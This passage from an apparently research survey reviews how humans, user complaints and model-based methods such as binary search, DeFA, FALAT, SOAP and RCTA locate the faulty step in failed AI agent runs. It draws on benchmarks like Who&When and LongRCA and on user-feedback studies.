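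In the second study, people judged finished answers using three new displays. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The sales run would look reasonable in a flowchart too, since finding a file, converting the figures and writing a table are the usual steps for that job. A checklist that included "figures are for 2025" would at least draw attention to the year. But the checklists in these studies repeated what was in the agent's log, so that item could have been ticked even if it was false.

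For the third study, the researchers linked an improved checklist to the full log and compared it with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong. The share of correct judgments rose from 72.9% with the ordinary display to 77.1% with the checklist, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two fewer correct answers with the checklist.

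With the new display, confidence rose more than accuracy. Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.56 for confidence and 0.18 for accuracy. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the ordinary one, a g of 0.85. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the last one runs from 0.01 to 1.88. People also seemed to catch errors faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But a developer who hopes to learn from complaints should worry about the errors people missed, because users who confidently accept a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

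### Finding the place in the log

The Magentic-UI participants judged answers and didn't have to name a faulty step. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that task with VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram of connected steps. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten excerpts from real sessions, half shown as diagrams and half as plain logs. With the diagrams, they were right 95% of the time and took an average of 44.0 seconds, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the plain logs.

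That is a large improvement, but only some of the questions were about where an error occurred. Others tested general understanding or asked for the root cause, and the researchers don't give separate results for each type. Choosing from a few suggested answers is also much easier than picking one step from a log of 156.

The diagram helps most when the software has recorded a failure. In one of Yan and colleagues' case studies, a user saw three steps marked in red. The first was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no harm. The other two both happened because the agent had no tool for writing files. By checking what followed, the user could dismiss the first error and find the cause of the others. In the sales run, every command works, so no step would be marked in red.

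To measure whether people find the right step, researchers need to know which step that is. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted the errors themselves. They took correct solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, averaging about four steps each, and inserted a single error into some of them. Fifty people recruited in university classes then looked for errors in solutions written in six formats:

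| Format | Found the planted step | Reported an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Reasoning chosen by a vote among several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Reusable template | 52.2% | 17.4% |

People did very well with plain step-by-step reasoning, but with some other formats they missed the planted step almost half the time, even though they had only about four steps to check. More participants preferred the planned format than any other. The comparison between formats is uneven because only two formats had planted errors in the factual problems. Still, these results give reason to doubt that careful readers of a much longer log always find the error.

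### A scientist supervising real experiments

In Luthra and colleagues' X-ray experiments, one expert scientist directed a team of agents doing real work at a research facility, in three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. One agent led the team, and others specialised in tasks such as operating the instrument and analysing the data. The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third.

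These percentages cover only errors that someone corrected, so the scientist may have caught a smaller share of all errors. A language model identified the errors and who caught them, although other models and a human annotator confirmed most of the sequences they checked. The percentages also don't measure how well the scientist would have done alone, because the agents were checking one another's work.

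The scientist often noticed problems in plots of the results. In the third session, the agents had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist saw in a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. A specialist agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. The scientist had described the visible contradiction precisely enough for an agent to trace the cause, without identifying the faulty step.

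Some of the scientist's remarks were wrong. In the same session, the scientist said that no data had been collected yet, and the lead agent corrected this by pointing to the files on disk. A program that assumes every complaint stems from a faulty step would have searched for one here.

### Mistakes or fair answers

When two people blame different steps, at least one may have made a mistake, or both answers may be reasonable. The agreement rate is consistent with either explanation. Suppose each LongRCA run has one right answer, the students work independently, and two wrong answers never coincide. Two students then agree only when both are right. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*², so an agreement rate of 40.3% means that *p* is about 0.63. If instead nobody makes a mistake, but each run has *k* equally good answers and the students choose among them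 at random, they agree with probability 1/*k*, so 40.3% corresponds to about 2.5 good answers per run.

There is good evidence that people make mistakes. Lim and colleagues' participants missed planted errors in very short solutions, and the LongRCA students agreed more after practice. The experts who reviewed the students' work also settled on one step in most runs, although experts can do that by choosing between two reasonable answers. The large gaps between the students' answers could come from mistakes or from runs with more than one reasonable answer. A student who overlooks an early error will probably name a later one, which may be dozens of steps away.

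There is also good evidence that some runs have more than one fair answer. In the sales run, steps 12 and 26 both count because correcting either would have saved the report. The errors that Deshpande and colleagues counted give annotators many other candidates. Lim and colleagues' participants disagreed even about correct solutions when the question was less definite. When they were asked which of about four steps led most directly to the answer, their agreement had an alpha of only 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format.

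In and colleagues treat their specialists' disagreement as evidence that failures inherently allow several explanations, but their data don't establish this. When only one specialist marked a step, that specialist may have viewed the task differently or misread the step, or the other two may have overlooked it. The specialists wrote down their reasons, so the researchers could have shown each of them the others' reasons and asked whether they still disagreed.

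Asking students to reply to their colleagues' notes would be a simple way to separate mistakes from disagreements about the standard. A student who had blamed step 26 of the sales run might read a colleague's note about step 12 and reply, "I didn't notice the file name," which would indicate a mistake. If the student had noticed the file but thought the agent was entitled to open it, the disagreement would be about the standard. People may give way to a confident colleague, so the researchers should collect these replies separately and in writing.

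Researchers could run a stricter test by inserting one error into a long run that would otherwise succeed, letting the agent continue from there, and asking several people to find the error. If they disagreed as much as the LongRCA students did, and the agent had made no other mistake that mattered, most of the disagreement would have to come from missed or misread evidence. If nearly all of them found the inserted error, the disagreement about natural failures would more likely come from runs with several reasonable answers.

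If researchers can replay a run, they could also rerun the agent with each suspected step corrected separately, as DoVer does. If each correction usually makes the run succeed, both annotators have found a useful place to repair it. If only one does, the other annotator's step is a poor target for correction, even if it contains a real error. Agreement alone wouldn't show that a step is worth correcting, because two people can agree on a step that made no measurable difference, like half of the human-marked steps that Shen and colleagues tested.

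Both explanations probably apply to these benchmarks, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Until someone does, a developer whose careful readers pick different steps should keep both steps and the readers' reasons. The reasons may show that one reader missed something, and they are much easier to check than a step number alone.

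## What users' complaints in real sessions contain

Users' complaints are shorter and more varied than annotators' notes, because annotators read a whole log and write down their reasons, while users are busy with something else and usually complain only to get a better result from the next attempt. Researchers don't agree on which messages count as complaints.

### How often people complain

The lowest estimate comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which studied about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant in the spring of 2025. A language model rated the sentiment of each message that followed a reply. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive. The model often mistook pasted error messages for annoyance, so the researchers removed the error text from messages rated negative and rated the remaining text again.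 A developer who pasted an error without comment would probably not count as complaining.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of ways to reward coding agents, counts a pasted error as a complaint if the agent's work caused it. Its data come from 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the team's own company. Of the engineers' messages after the opening request, 20.0% were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neither.

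*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%. The pushback figure includes users who changed their minds ("actually, let's do X instead") as well as those who complained. The model that labelled the messages was also unreliable. When it only had to decide whether a message was pushback, it was right in 79 of 100 test cases. At that error rate, the true figure could be anywhere from 25%, if every mistake was a false alarm, to 67%, if every mistake was a miss.

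The highest figures are from Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They read 108 chatbot conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat, and marked every later message that reacted to the previous answer, including praise, requests for missing information and attempts to rephrase the original request.

| Study | What counts | Share of messages or turns |
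|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Negative sentiment in the user's own words | 7% |
| *The Verification Horizon* | A negative judgment of the last response, including pasted errors | 20% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Corrections, rejections, failure reports and changes of mind | 46% |
| Liu and colleagues | Any reaction, including praise and rephrasing | 72% (LMSYS), 92% (WildChat) |

The users and tools also differ, so the definitions can't explain the whole range. The 20% figure is probably the most useful for tracing complaints to steps, because it includes reports of failure but leaves out most changes of mind.

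All these figures exclude dissatisfied users who said nothing. The Google developers could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but did so for only 0.6% of turns. Baumann and colleagues' logs become public only when a developer saves the code, so they leave out sessions where the developer threw everything away.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, studied 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 messages, 17.8% followed such a reply. The researchers tested whether programs could identify these messages. The best average precision (the share of flagged messages that were correct, averaged over looser and stricter settings) was about 33%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. The dataset is small, and more training data might help, but many users evidently carry on without saying clearly that they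 are unhappy, so a developer can't treat a run without a complaint as a success.

### What people say when they do complain

Liu and colleagues divide negative feedback into four types. The user may rephrase the request, say the answer is wrong, say it is wrong and explain how to correct it, or ask for something that was missing. Baumann and colleagues use three types. A correction supplies a fact or a new direction ("you changed the wrong file"), a rejection refuses the work without explaining why ("undo that"), and a failure report describes something broken ("I get a 404 now").

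Only a correction is likely to contain a remedy. A failure report describes a symptom, and a rejection or a rephrased request may contain neither. In one of Baumann and colleagues' sessions, a user asked the agent to update a README file, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word, so the information about the mistake is in the timing of the interruption rather than the wording.

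The timing of an interruption can help a good deal in locating the faulty step. Claude Code makes a particular tool call when it has finished a plan and is about to carry it out. These calls are only 0.1% of all tool calls, but they were the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. A user who stops the agent at that moment has probably just read the plan and disliked it. An interruption in the middle of the work is harder to interpret because people often take a while to react to a problem.

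Complaints in words are more likely to name a part of the product than a point in the agent's work. *The Verification Horizon* prints 41 sample complaints, and hardly any contain a reference such as "after the search". Engineers wrote that a height was "still not restricted", that they couldn't see the delete button, or that the assistant had changed the wrong button. The examples were chosen to illustrate categories, so they don't show how common each kind is, but they suggest that a program that traces complaints to faulty steps will have to start from a button or a total more often than from a point in the run.

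The same study sorts the negative messages by reason:

| Reason | Share of negative messages |
|---|---|
| The agent understood the request but did it wrongly | 56.6% |
| It misunderstood the request | 21.1% |
| It left something out | 8.9% |
| It did more than the user asked | 6.3% |
| It was slow or long-winded | 4.9% |
| It presented the result badly | 2.1% |

A language model inferred these reasons from the conversation, and users often hadn't stated them. One message in the first category was just "Start over". The model also had to choose the first category whenever several applied, which raises that category's share. Still, at least a few per cent of complaints are about speed or presentation, for which looking for one false step would usually be pointless.

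### Why the useful details are missing

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about correcting chatbots and identified four barriers to useful feedback:

- **Common ground.** The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user starts a new conversation instead of explaining what went wrong.
- **Verifiability.** Checking the answer takes too much work, so the user skims it. One participant called this "more of a gut check".
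- **Communication.** The user can see a problem but can't put it into words.
- **Informativeness.** The user gives too little detail, often by just asking again. One participant put this down to "sheer laziness".

Some inexperienced participants didn't know they could correct a chatbot. Others gave up because doing the job themselves was faster. Giving up is usually sensible for users, who have no reason to spend time on a diagnosis that only the developer needs.

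Sharma and colleagues then built a chat interface meant to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two answers side by side, or open a panel where the model generated questions about what they meant. Twenty people did one writing task with this interface and another with ChatGPT.

| | ChatGPT | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
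| Feedback that said specifically what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clear wording were statistically significant. Participants said that attaching a comment to a passage saved them from copying text and explaining where the problem was. The interface changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the attached comments. The interface also took more effort to use, and participants were about equally satisfied with the final texts either way.

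A similar feature for agents would let the user of the sales report click on a figure or a step in the log to comment on it. That would make clear which search the user meant by "the search". But a user who had seen only the report could comment only on the table, which the agent wrote at step 40. Someone would still have to trace the problem back to the file at step 12.

### Complaints that add a new wish

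Even a specific complaint may not describe a fault in the earlier work. Liu and colleagues tested how much complaints help a model improve an answer. They took 1,000 LMSYS exchanges in which the user had reacted negatively and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new answers to each request. It wrote one from the request alone and the other from the request, the first answer and the complaint. A reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer then compared them.

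When the scoring took the complaint into account, both new answers usually beat the old one. The answer written from the request alone won 81% of the time, and the one written with the complaint won 89%. But when the two new answers were compared directly, the one written with the complaint won only 48% of the time. That fell to 19% when the reward model was given only the original request.

The stronger model apparently fixed many of the problems without being told about them. The drop to 19%, by contrast, probably occurred because many complaints add a wish that wasn't in the request. In one of Saito and colleagues' examples, a user asked for an Instagram profile text for a shop, got one and replied "SHORTER". Nothing in the original request suggested a shorter text, so the first answer failed to satisfy the user without breaking any instruction.

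Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. With complaints from WildChat, the results were:

| Training answers | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. Using answers to randomly chosen requests, without the complaints, gave the best WildBench scores, 28.74 and 56.16. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

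Praise can also mislead. Some LMSYS users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, so training on praise alone could reward the wrong behaviour.

These models are several generations old, and a chatbot's answer is much simpler than an agent's run. The noise is likely to matter more for agents. Liu and colleagues assume that each complaint is about the latest answer, though they acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one. Even if that assumption were correct in an agent session, the fault could be in any step since the user's last message, and a typical Claude Code exchange has about ten.

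### Watching people instead of asking them

If people leave so much out, a recording of what they did might be more informative than their complaints. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 24 people carried out tasks on 200 websites generated by two AI models. They then reviewed recordings of their own sessions and wrote 341 comments. Gemini 3.8, a model that can watch video, found 585 problems in 355 of the same recordings. The counts aren't quite comparable, since one comment may mention several problems.

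The two sources also differed in the kinds of problems they contained. Search and its results accounted for 26.5% of the problems from the recordings but 14.6% of the written comments. The shopping cart and checkout accounted for 9.1% and 19.6%, respectively. The participants had just watched the recordings, so forgetting is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Some may have thought their trouble with the search was their own fault, or not worth writing down.

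A coding agent then repaired the websites, and the researchers trained the original models on the repaired versions. For comparison, they also used problems that an AI agent had found by trying the tasks, and problems that another had found by reading the code. The trained models built 14 new websites, on which an AI agent attempted 184 tasks:

| Source of the criticism | Items | Tasks completed, Inkling-Small | Tasks completed, Qwen3.8-27B |
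|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Users' written comments | 341 | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Recordings of users | 585 | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| An AI agent trying the tasks | 544 | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| An AI agent reading the code | 2,979 | 71.7% | 83.2% |

Recordings beat written comments for both models. Recordings also produced more items, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason, because reading the code produced by far the most items and the worst results. The AI agent's own attempts did nearly as well as the recordings of people, with a difference of four tasks for one model and two for the other, so the advantage may come from trying to use the website, whoever does it. People who compared the finished websites also rated the models trained on recordings highest, but the margins of error overlapped.

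Li and colleagues' method includes a simple form of grounding. After the coding agent repairs a website, a program finds the step that last wrote each changed line and puts the correction there. This works well when the faulty line is itself the mistake. In the sales run, however, it would lead to the table at step 40 instead of the wrong file.

### Vague, misplaced or mistaken

A complaint can fail to identify the faulty step for three reasons. It may be vague, as when the user of the sales report says "this is wrong". It may blame the wrong step, as when the user says "you got the exchange rates wrong" but the error is in another step. Or there may be no faulty step, as when a user rejects a correct report because they remember last year's totals.

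Vague, misplaced and unfounded complaints need different responses. A vague complaint leaves every step as a candidate, and asking the user a question may narrow them down. If the complaint names the wrong place, the developer should still accept that the run failed but search elsewhere. If nothing was wrong, the developer should not search, because any step the search found would be a sound one. A program that handles all three by lowering its confidence in the complaint would discount the user's correct report of failure in the second case.

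Users' complaints are often vague. In the ChatGPT sessions that Sharma and colleagues studied, about a third of the feedback didn't say specifically what to change, even though participants were working on a set task for the study.

*The Verification Horizon* has the most direct figures on mistaken complaints. Its labelling model records what the user expressed and, separately, whether the judgment was fair. If the agent can't read a file because another program has locked it, and the user calls this ridiculous, the model labels the message negative but unfair. It labels a user's approval of code with an obvious bug positive but unfair. The model marked only about 0.8% of negative messages as unfair, which would be roughly 650 out of 82,000. It labelled 98.9% of all the users' evaluations reasonable.

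That rate is probably too low. The labelling model's input left out the agent's reasoning and most of the tool output, so the model often had little evidence to contradict a user. The paper reports that 60.8% of messages were negative in failed conversations and 7.6% in successful ones, but the same model labelled which conversations had failed. The users were also senior engineers, who may make fewer unfounded complaints than other people. Nam and colleagues warn that a correct answer may frustrate a developer who doesn't understand it.

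None of these studies measures how often users name the wrong step. The fairness label can't be used instead, because it concerns the agent's performance and not the step the user named. If a user blamed the exchange rates for the incorrect sales report, the complaint would probably be labelled fair, because the report was wrong and the labelling model might not detect that the conversion at step 23 was correct.

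Measuring how well complaints locate the faulty step would require complaints in users' own words, matched to runs whose faults are known. One dataset of telecom complaints has labelled causes. SWE-chat has complaints and full logs but no labels for the faulty steps, and adding them would be difficult because annotators disagree about which step is at fault. It would be easier to begin with complaints that name a file, a command or a value, and check in the log whether the agent handled it correctly.

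## How models search a record for the faulty step

A developer often knows only that a run failed, because the user just wrote "this is wrong" or an automatic test rejected the result. Identifying the faulty step from only the log and the knowledge that the run failed is called failure attribution. Researchers usually give this task to a language model, which can read the whole log but has no hint about where to look.

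### Reading everything, stepping through, or halving

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three procedures on Who&When, and most later studies compare their own methods with these three. In the all-at-once procedure, the model gets the task and the full log and names a step in a single answer. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads the log from the beginning, judges after each new step whether that step contains the decisive error, and stops at the first yes. In binary search, the model predicts which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this within that half until one step is left.

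| Procedure | Questions for the 48-step sales run | Steps read in total | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 1 | 48 | 26 or 40, where the trouble is easier to see |
| Step-by-step | 12 if it stops at step 12, 48 if it never stops | 78 or 1,176 | A harmless earlier mistake, or 26 |
| Binary search | 5 or 6 | At most 95 | Anything from 25 to 48 |

The step-by-step totals are high because the model rereads the earlier steps each time.

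All-at-once reading gives the model all the evidence, but the model still has to connect a file opened at step 12 with dates printed at step 26. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists three common mistakes. The model may take harmless exploration for an error, concentrate on the final answer, or miss an early unsupported decision that shaped everything after it, like the one at step 12 in this run.

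Step-by-step reading has the opposite problem, because the model judges step 12 before it has seen the dates. If the file name doesn't show the year, step 12 looks correct, and the model will probably stop at step 26. It may also stop too soon. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. Each run had an average of 7.62 errors, only one of them critical, and the agents later repaired 61.9% of the others. A model that stops at the first real error will therefore often stop at one that did no lasting harm.

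A false alarm also becomes more likely as the model checks more steps. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has a 57% chance of getting through the first 11 steps of the sales run without a false alarm, but only about a 3% chance of getting through 70 sound steps.

Binary search needs few model calls, but it can't correct a wrong choice. In the sales run, the model first decides whether the error lies in steps 1–24 or 25–48. The wrong file is at step 12, in the first half, while the December dates, the table and the report are all in the second. A model that chooses the second half excludes step 12 from the rest of the search. Even if it chose correctly 90% of the time, it would get six choices in a row right only 53% of the time.

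None of the three methods is reliably the best. *DeFA* tested them with three recent models on all 184 Who&When runs. All-at-once named the exact step in 14.7–17.9% of runs, step-by-step in 22.3–27.2% and binary search in 31.5–37.5%. All-at-once was off by exactly one step more often than it was right. That error would hardly trouble a person checking the log, but it would send a training signal to the wrong step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), binary search with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 2.7% on the shorter Who&When runs and 59.9% on another benchmark.

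Better models have helped a good deal. The best scores in the original Who&When paper were 25.5% on the shorter runs, which used agent teams assembled by a program, and 8.8% on the longer runs, which used a hand-built system. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.4% on the shorter runs from prompting alone with GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on the longer ones with Claude Opus 4.8. Its scores on the longer runs are all multiples of 1/28, so each run probably counts for about 3.6 percentage points.

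### Following a wrong value back to its source

In a failed run, the steps that look worst are often consequences of an earlier error. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover stand out much more than the click.

Dependency tracing handles this by identifying which steps used the results of others. In the sales run, the report at step 48 repeats the table from step 40, which contains the figures converted at step 23. Those figures depend on the exchange rates found at steps 20–22 and the file opened at step 12. The rates are correct, so the search continues to the file, which holds 2024 figures although the request was for 2025. The file search had returned the files for both years, so the agent made the error at step 12, when it opened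 the wrong one.

Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, have a model start by writing down how the task ought to be done. It sees the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agent's own mistaken reasoning can't influence it. For the sales report, the result might include "use a file that covers 2025". The model then picks out suspicious steps and labels the links between them. Four of the six labels do most of the work:

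| Link | Meaning | Example from the sales run or a variant of it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | The later step builds on the earlier one | Step 23 converts the figures read at step 12 |
| Error shift | The later step introduces a new error | Step 12 opens the wrong one of the two files found by step 10 |
| Correction | The later step repairs the earlier one | The agent misstates the financial year at step 3 and corrects it at step 5 |
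| Dead end | No later step uses the result | The agent looks up last year's press release and ignores it |

The program drops steps whose effects were corrected or never used. If a later step builds on an error, the search moves back to the earlier step. The model then considers up to three remaining candidates and judges whether correcting each one would have led to the right answer. It picks the earliest candidate that passes this test and compares it with the two steps on either side.

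FALAT's best exact-step accuracy was 46.0% on the shorter Who&When runs and 29.1% on the longer ones. When Rafi and colleagues removed the link labels, accuracy fell by 4.7 and 3.4 points. It fell by 10.3 and 5.0 points when they removed the layered summaries of the log, so much of the benefit may come from organising a long record rather than from the tracing. FALAT also relies on the model's opinion of whether a correction would have saved the run, without rerunning the agent to check. The reruns by Shen and colleagues gave good reason to distrust such opinions.

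*DeFA* uses rules to link each tool request to its result and each delegated task to its execution, and a model to link later steps to the earlier content they use. In the film-ranking example, these links explain why the faulty step is 16 rather than 12. The table retrieved at step 12 correctly ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth, with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but at step 16 the agent left out *Demon Slayer* and counted *Wonder Woman 1984*.

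DeFA identified the exact faulty step in 48.9–52.7% of the Who&When runs, depending on the model, which was 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points better than the best of seven other methods. On 300 runs with planted errors, it scored 76.3–80.3%, but all-at-once reading scored 68.3–71.7% on the same runs. Planted errors in short runs seem to be much easier to locate than the mistakes agents make by themselves.

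An error may also be a mistaken belief rather than a wrong number. Wang, Feng and colleagues' method, DRIFT, lists the claims an agent relies on, checks whether the log supports them and notes which later parts of the run use them. The sales agent assumes, without saying so, that its file contains 2025 figures. This claim is unsupported at step 12, the dates contradict it at step 26, and the table depends on it at step 40. DRIFT would mark each place where the agent relied on the claim, not just the first. DRIFT improved accuracy in finding the first error by up to 30 percentage points.

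These methods need a model to describe the links, which takes many calls. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, estimates them from attention, the weights a language model uses to decide how much each piece of text draws on earlier text. It first gives each step *i* a score S(i) for how unusual the step is, then adds a share of the scores of later steps:

S̃(i) = S(i) + γ · B(i), where B(i) = Σ w(i,t) · S(t) / Σ w(i,t).

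The sums run over all later steps *t*, w(i,t) measures the attention from step *t* to step *i*, and γ is between 0 and 1. In the sales run, the suspicious steps that draw on step 12 would raise its score, but step 40 would also raise the score of step 26, so the earliest step doesn't automatically score highest. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP scored 47.6% on the shorter Who&When runs and 34.5% on the longer ones, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best other method using that model. SOAP needs a collection of other failed runs, and a few labelled ones to choose its settings.

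Tracing works best when an error passes from step to step. At step 26 the agent failed to react to the dates, and because it never made that check, there is no value to trace back to it. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that FALAT may miss links between distant steps because it processes the log in separate blocks. They also acknowledge that it assumes a small number of errors explains the failure, which doesn't suit failures that build up gradually.

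### Was the error already in the instruction?

When several agents share a task, the one that makes a visible mistake may only have been following instructions. Zhang and colleagues, who built LongRCA Bench, designed the Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA) method with this in mind.

RCTA cuts the log into segments of at most 80 steps. A model summarises each segment, lists steps that might matter and combines the summaries into an outline of the run. A program then fetches the original text of up to 80 listed steps, so that the final judgment doesn't rest on summaries alone. It also adds any earlier instruction in the log from one agent to another that bears on a listed step. Finally, the model compares the instructions with what the agents did and decides whether the error was inherited or new.

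The sales run has only one agent, so RCTA would have no instructions to add. In a run with two agents, a planning agent might write "Open the 2024 file" at step 11, and a second agent might open it at step 12. The error would then be at step 11. If the planner had asked for the 2025 file and the second agent had still opened the 2024 one, the error would be at step 12.

The added instructions seem to help specifically when the reference step is itself an instruction. Removing them lowered accuracy by 26.8 points in 41 such test runs but didn't change it in 39 other runs from the same kinds of agent team. This comparison was exploratory, and across all 200 test runs, removing any one component of RCTA had no statistically significant effect.

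The model also often chooses the wrong step when the right one is among the excerpts it is given. Replacing the retrieved steps with an equal number of evenly spaced ones meant that the excerpts included the reference step 25.5 percentage points less often, but exact-step accuracy fell by only 6 points.

### Why the scores fall on LongRCA

Zhang and colleagues ran RCTA and five earlier methods on all 1,140 LongRCA runs with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One of the five, ECHO, combines summaries at several levels of detail with a vote among model-written analyses.

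| Method | Exact step, all runs | Within five steps, all runs | Exact step, runs of 10–63 steps | Exact step, runs of 221–728 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 7.6% | 19.9% | 21.4% | 1.9% |
| Step-by-step | 5.3% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.5% |
| Binary search | 3.4% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 24.7% | 27.9% | 6.1% |
| FALAT | 2.8% | 12.5% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 37.4% | 34.8% | 23.6% |

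With the same model, the five earlier methods scored 30.4–36.4% on Who&When, and RCTA scored 41.8%. Run length is only one possible reason that these scores differ from those on LongRCA. The median run has 10 steps in Who&When and 145 in LongRCA, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, in how their agents work together and in what counts as one step. LongRCA's annotators followed more detailed rules about repaired errors and instructions. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on it.

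The comparison is even harder because a random guess is right 10% of the time in a 10-step run but 0.7% of the time in a 145-step run. ECHO's 13.2% on LongRCA is therefore a larger multiple of chance than any of the five methods' scores on Who&When.

The results within LongRCA suggest that long logs are harder. Every method did better on the shortest group of runs than on any longer group. But the groups contain different mixtures of tasks, and RCTA did better on the longest group than on the three in the middle. Within the travel-planning runs and another set of everyday service tasks, all six methods were less accurate on the logs with the most text than on those with the least. The number of steps after the error had no consistent effect. A better-controlled test would insert harmless, irrelevant steps into short failed runs and compare how well the same model finds the same error with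 and without them.

Scores also depend on the model. On a fixed subset of 200 LongRCA runs, FALAT scored 2.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0% with Kimi K3, so its last place in the table reflects the model as much as dependency tracing. RCTA scored 27.0–31.5% with four of the five models tested and 13.5% with the smallest. RCTA's question about inherited errors mirrors the benchmark's rule for choosing the reference step, which gives it an advantage over the other methods.

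Details of the set-up can also affect scores more than the choice of method does. All-at-once scored at least 30.4% on the 184 Who&When runs in Zhang and colleagues' test, about twice what it scored on the same runs in the DeFA test. Scores vary even when the same set-up is repeated. Over three attempts on 30 logs, RCTA scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and any two attempts gave the same step for only 50–57% of the logs.

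The methods make different mistakes. Across six methods and four models, at least one combination named the reference step in 144 of the 200 runs. A user would still have to choose among up to 24 answers for each run, though other evidence might help narrow them down. A low score doesn't always mean a poor answer, since the students who labelled these runs often disagreed about the step too.

### Scoring well without reading the log

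A program can also score well by always naming the same place in the run, if the benchmark's reference steps tend to fall there.

In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) recorded AI models working on scientific tasks and found 116 runs with at least one error. Always choosing step 0, the first step, correctly located the first error in 68.1% of them. This result doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that monitoring the first tool calls could prevent most failures. They note that their software usually makes the first real action a tool call, which is where many of the errors occur. The runs are also very short, with a median of two steps across the main dataset. An automatic check found the errors, and since most of the runs in the dataset succeeded, many of the errors may have done no harm.

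The favoured position can also be the end of the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. On three sets of failed runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up while the task was still possible. Replaying the database changes confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. For the rest, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up as the faulty step, which puts it near the end by definition. When they scored only the failures with a confirmed step, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

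Models that read the log did worse than this rule, partly because they applied a different definition of the faulty step than the labels did. GPT-4o tended to pick an early cause instead of the step where the agent gave up. Giving another model, Mistral-Small-24B, the labeling convention raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's positional lift,

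L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed-position rule,

where the rules always name the first, middle or last step. To be fair to the method, they choose the best rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half. A rule that ignores the content has a lift of about zero, however high its accuracy.

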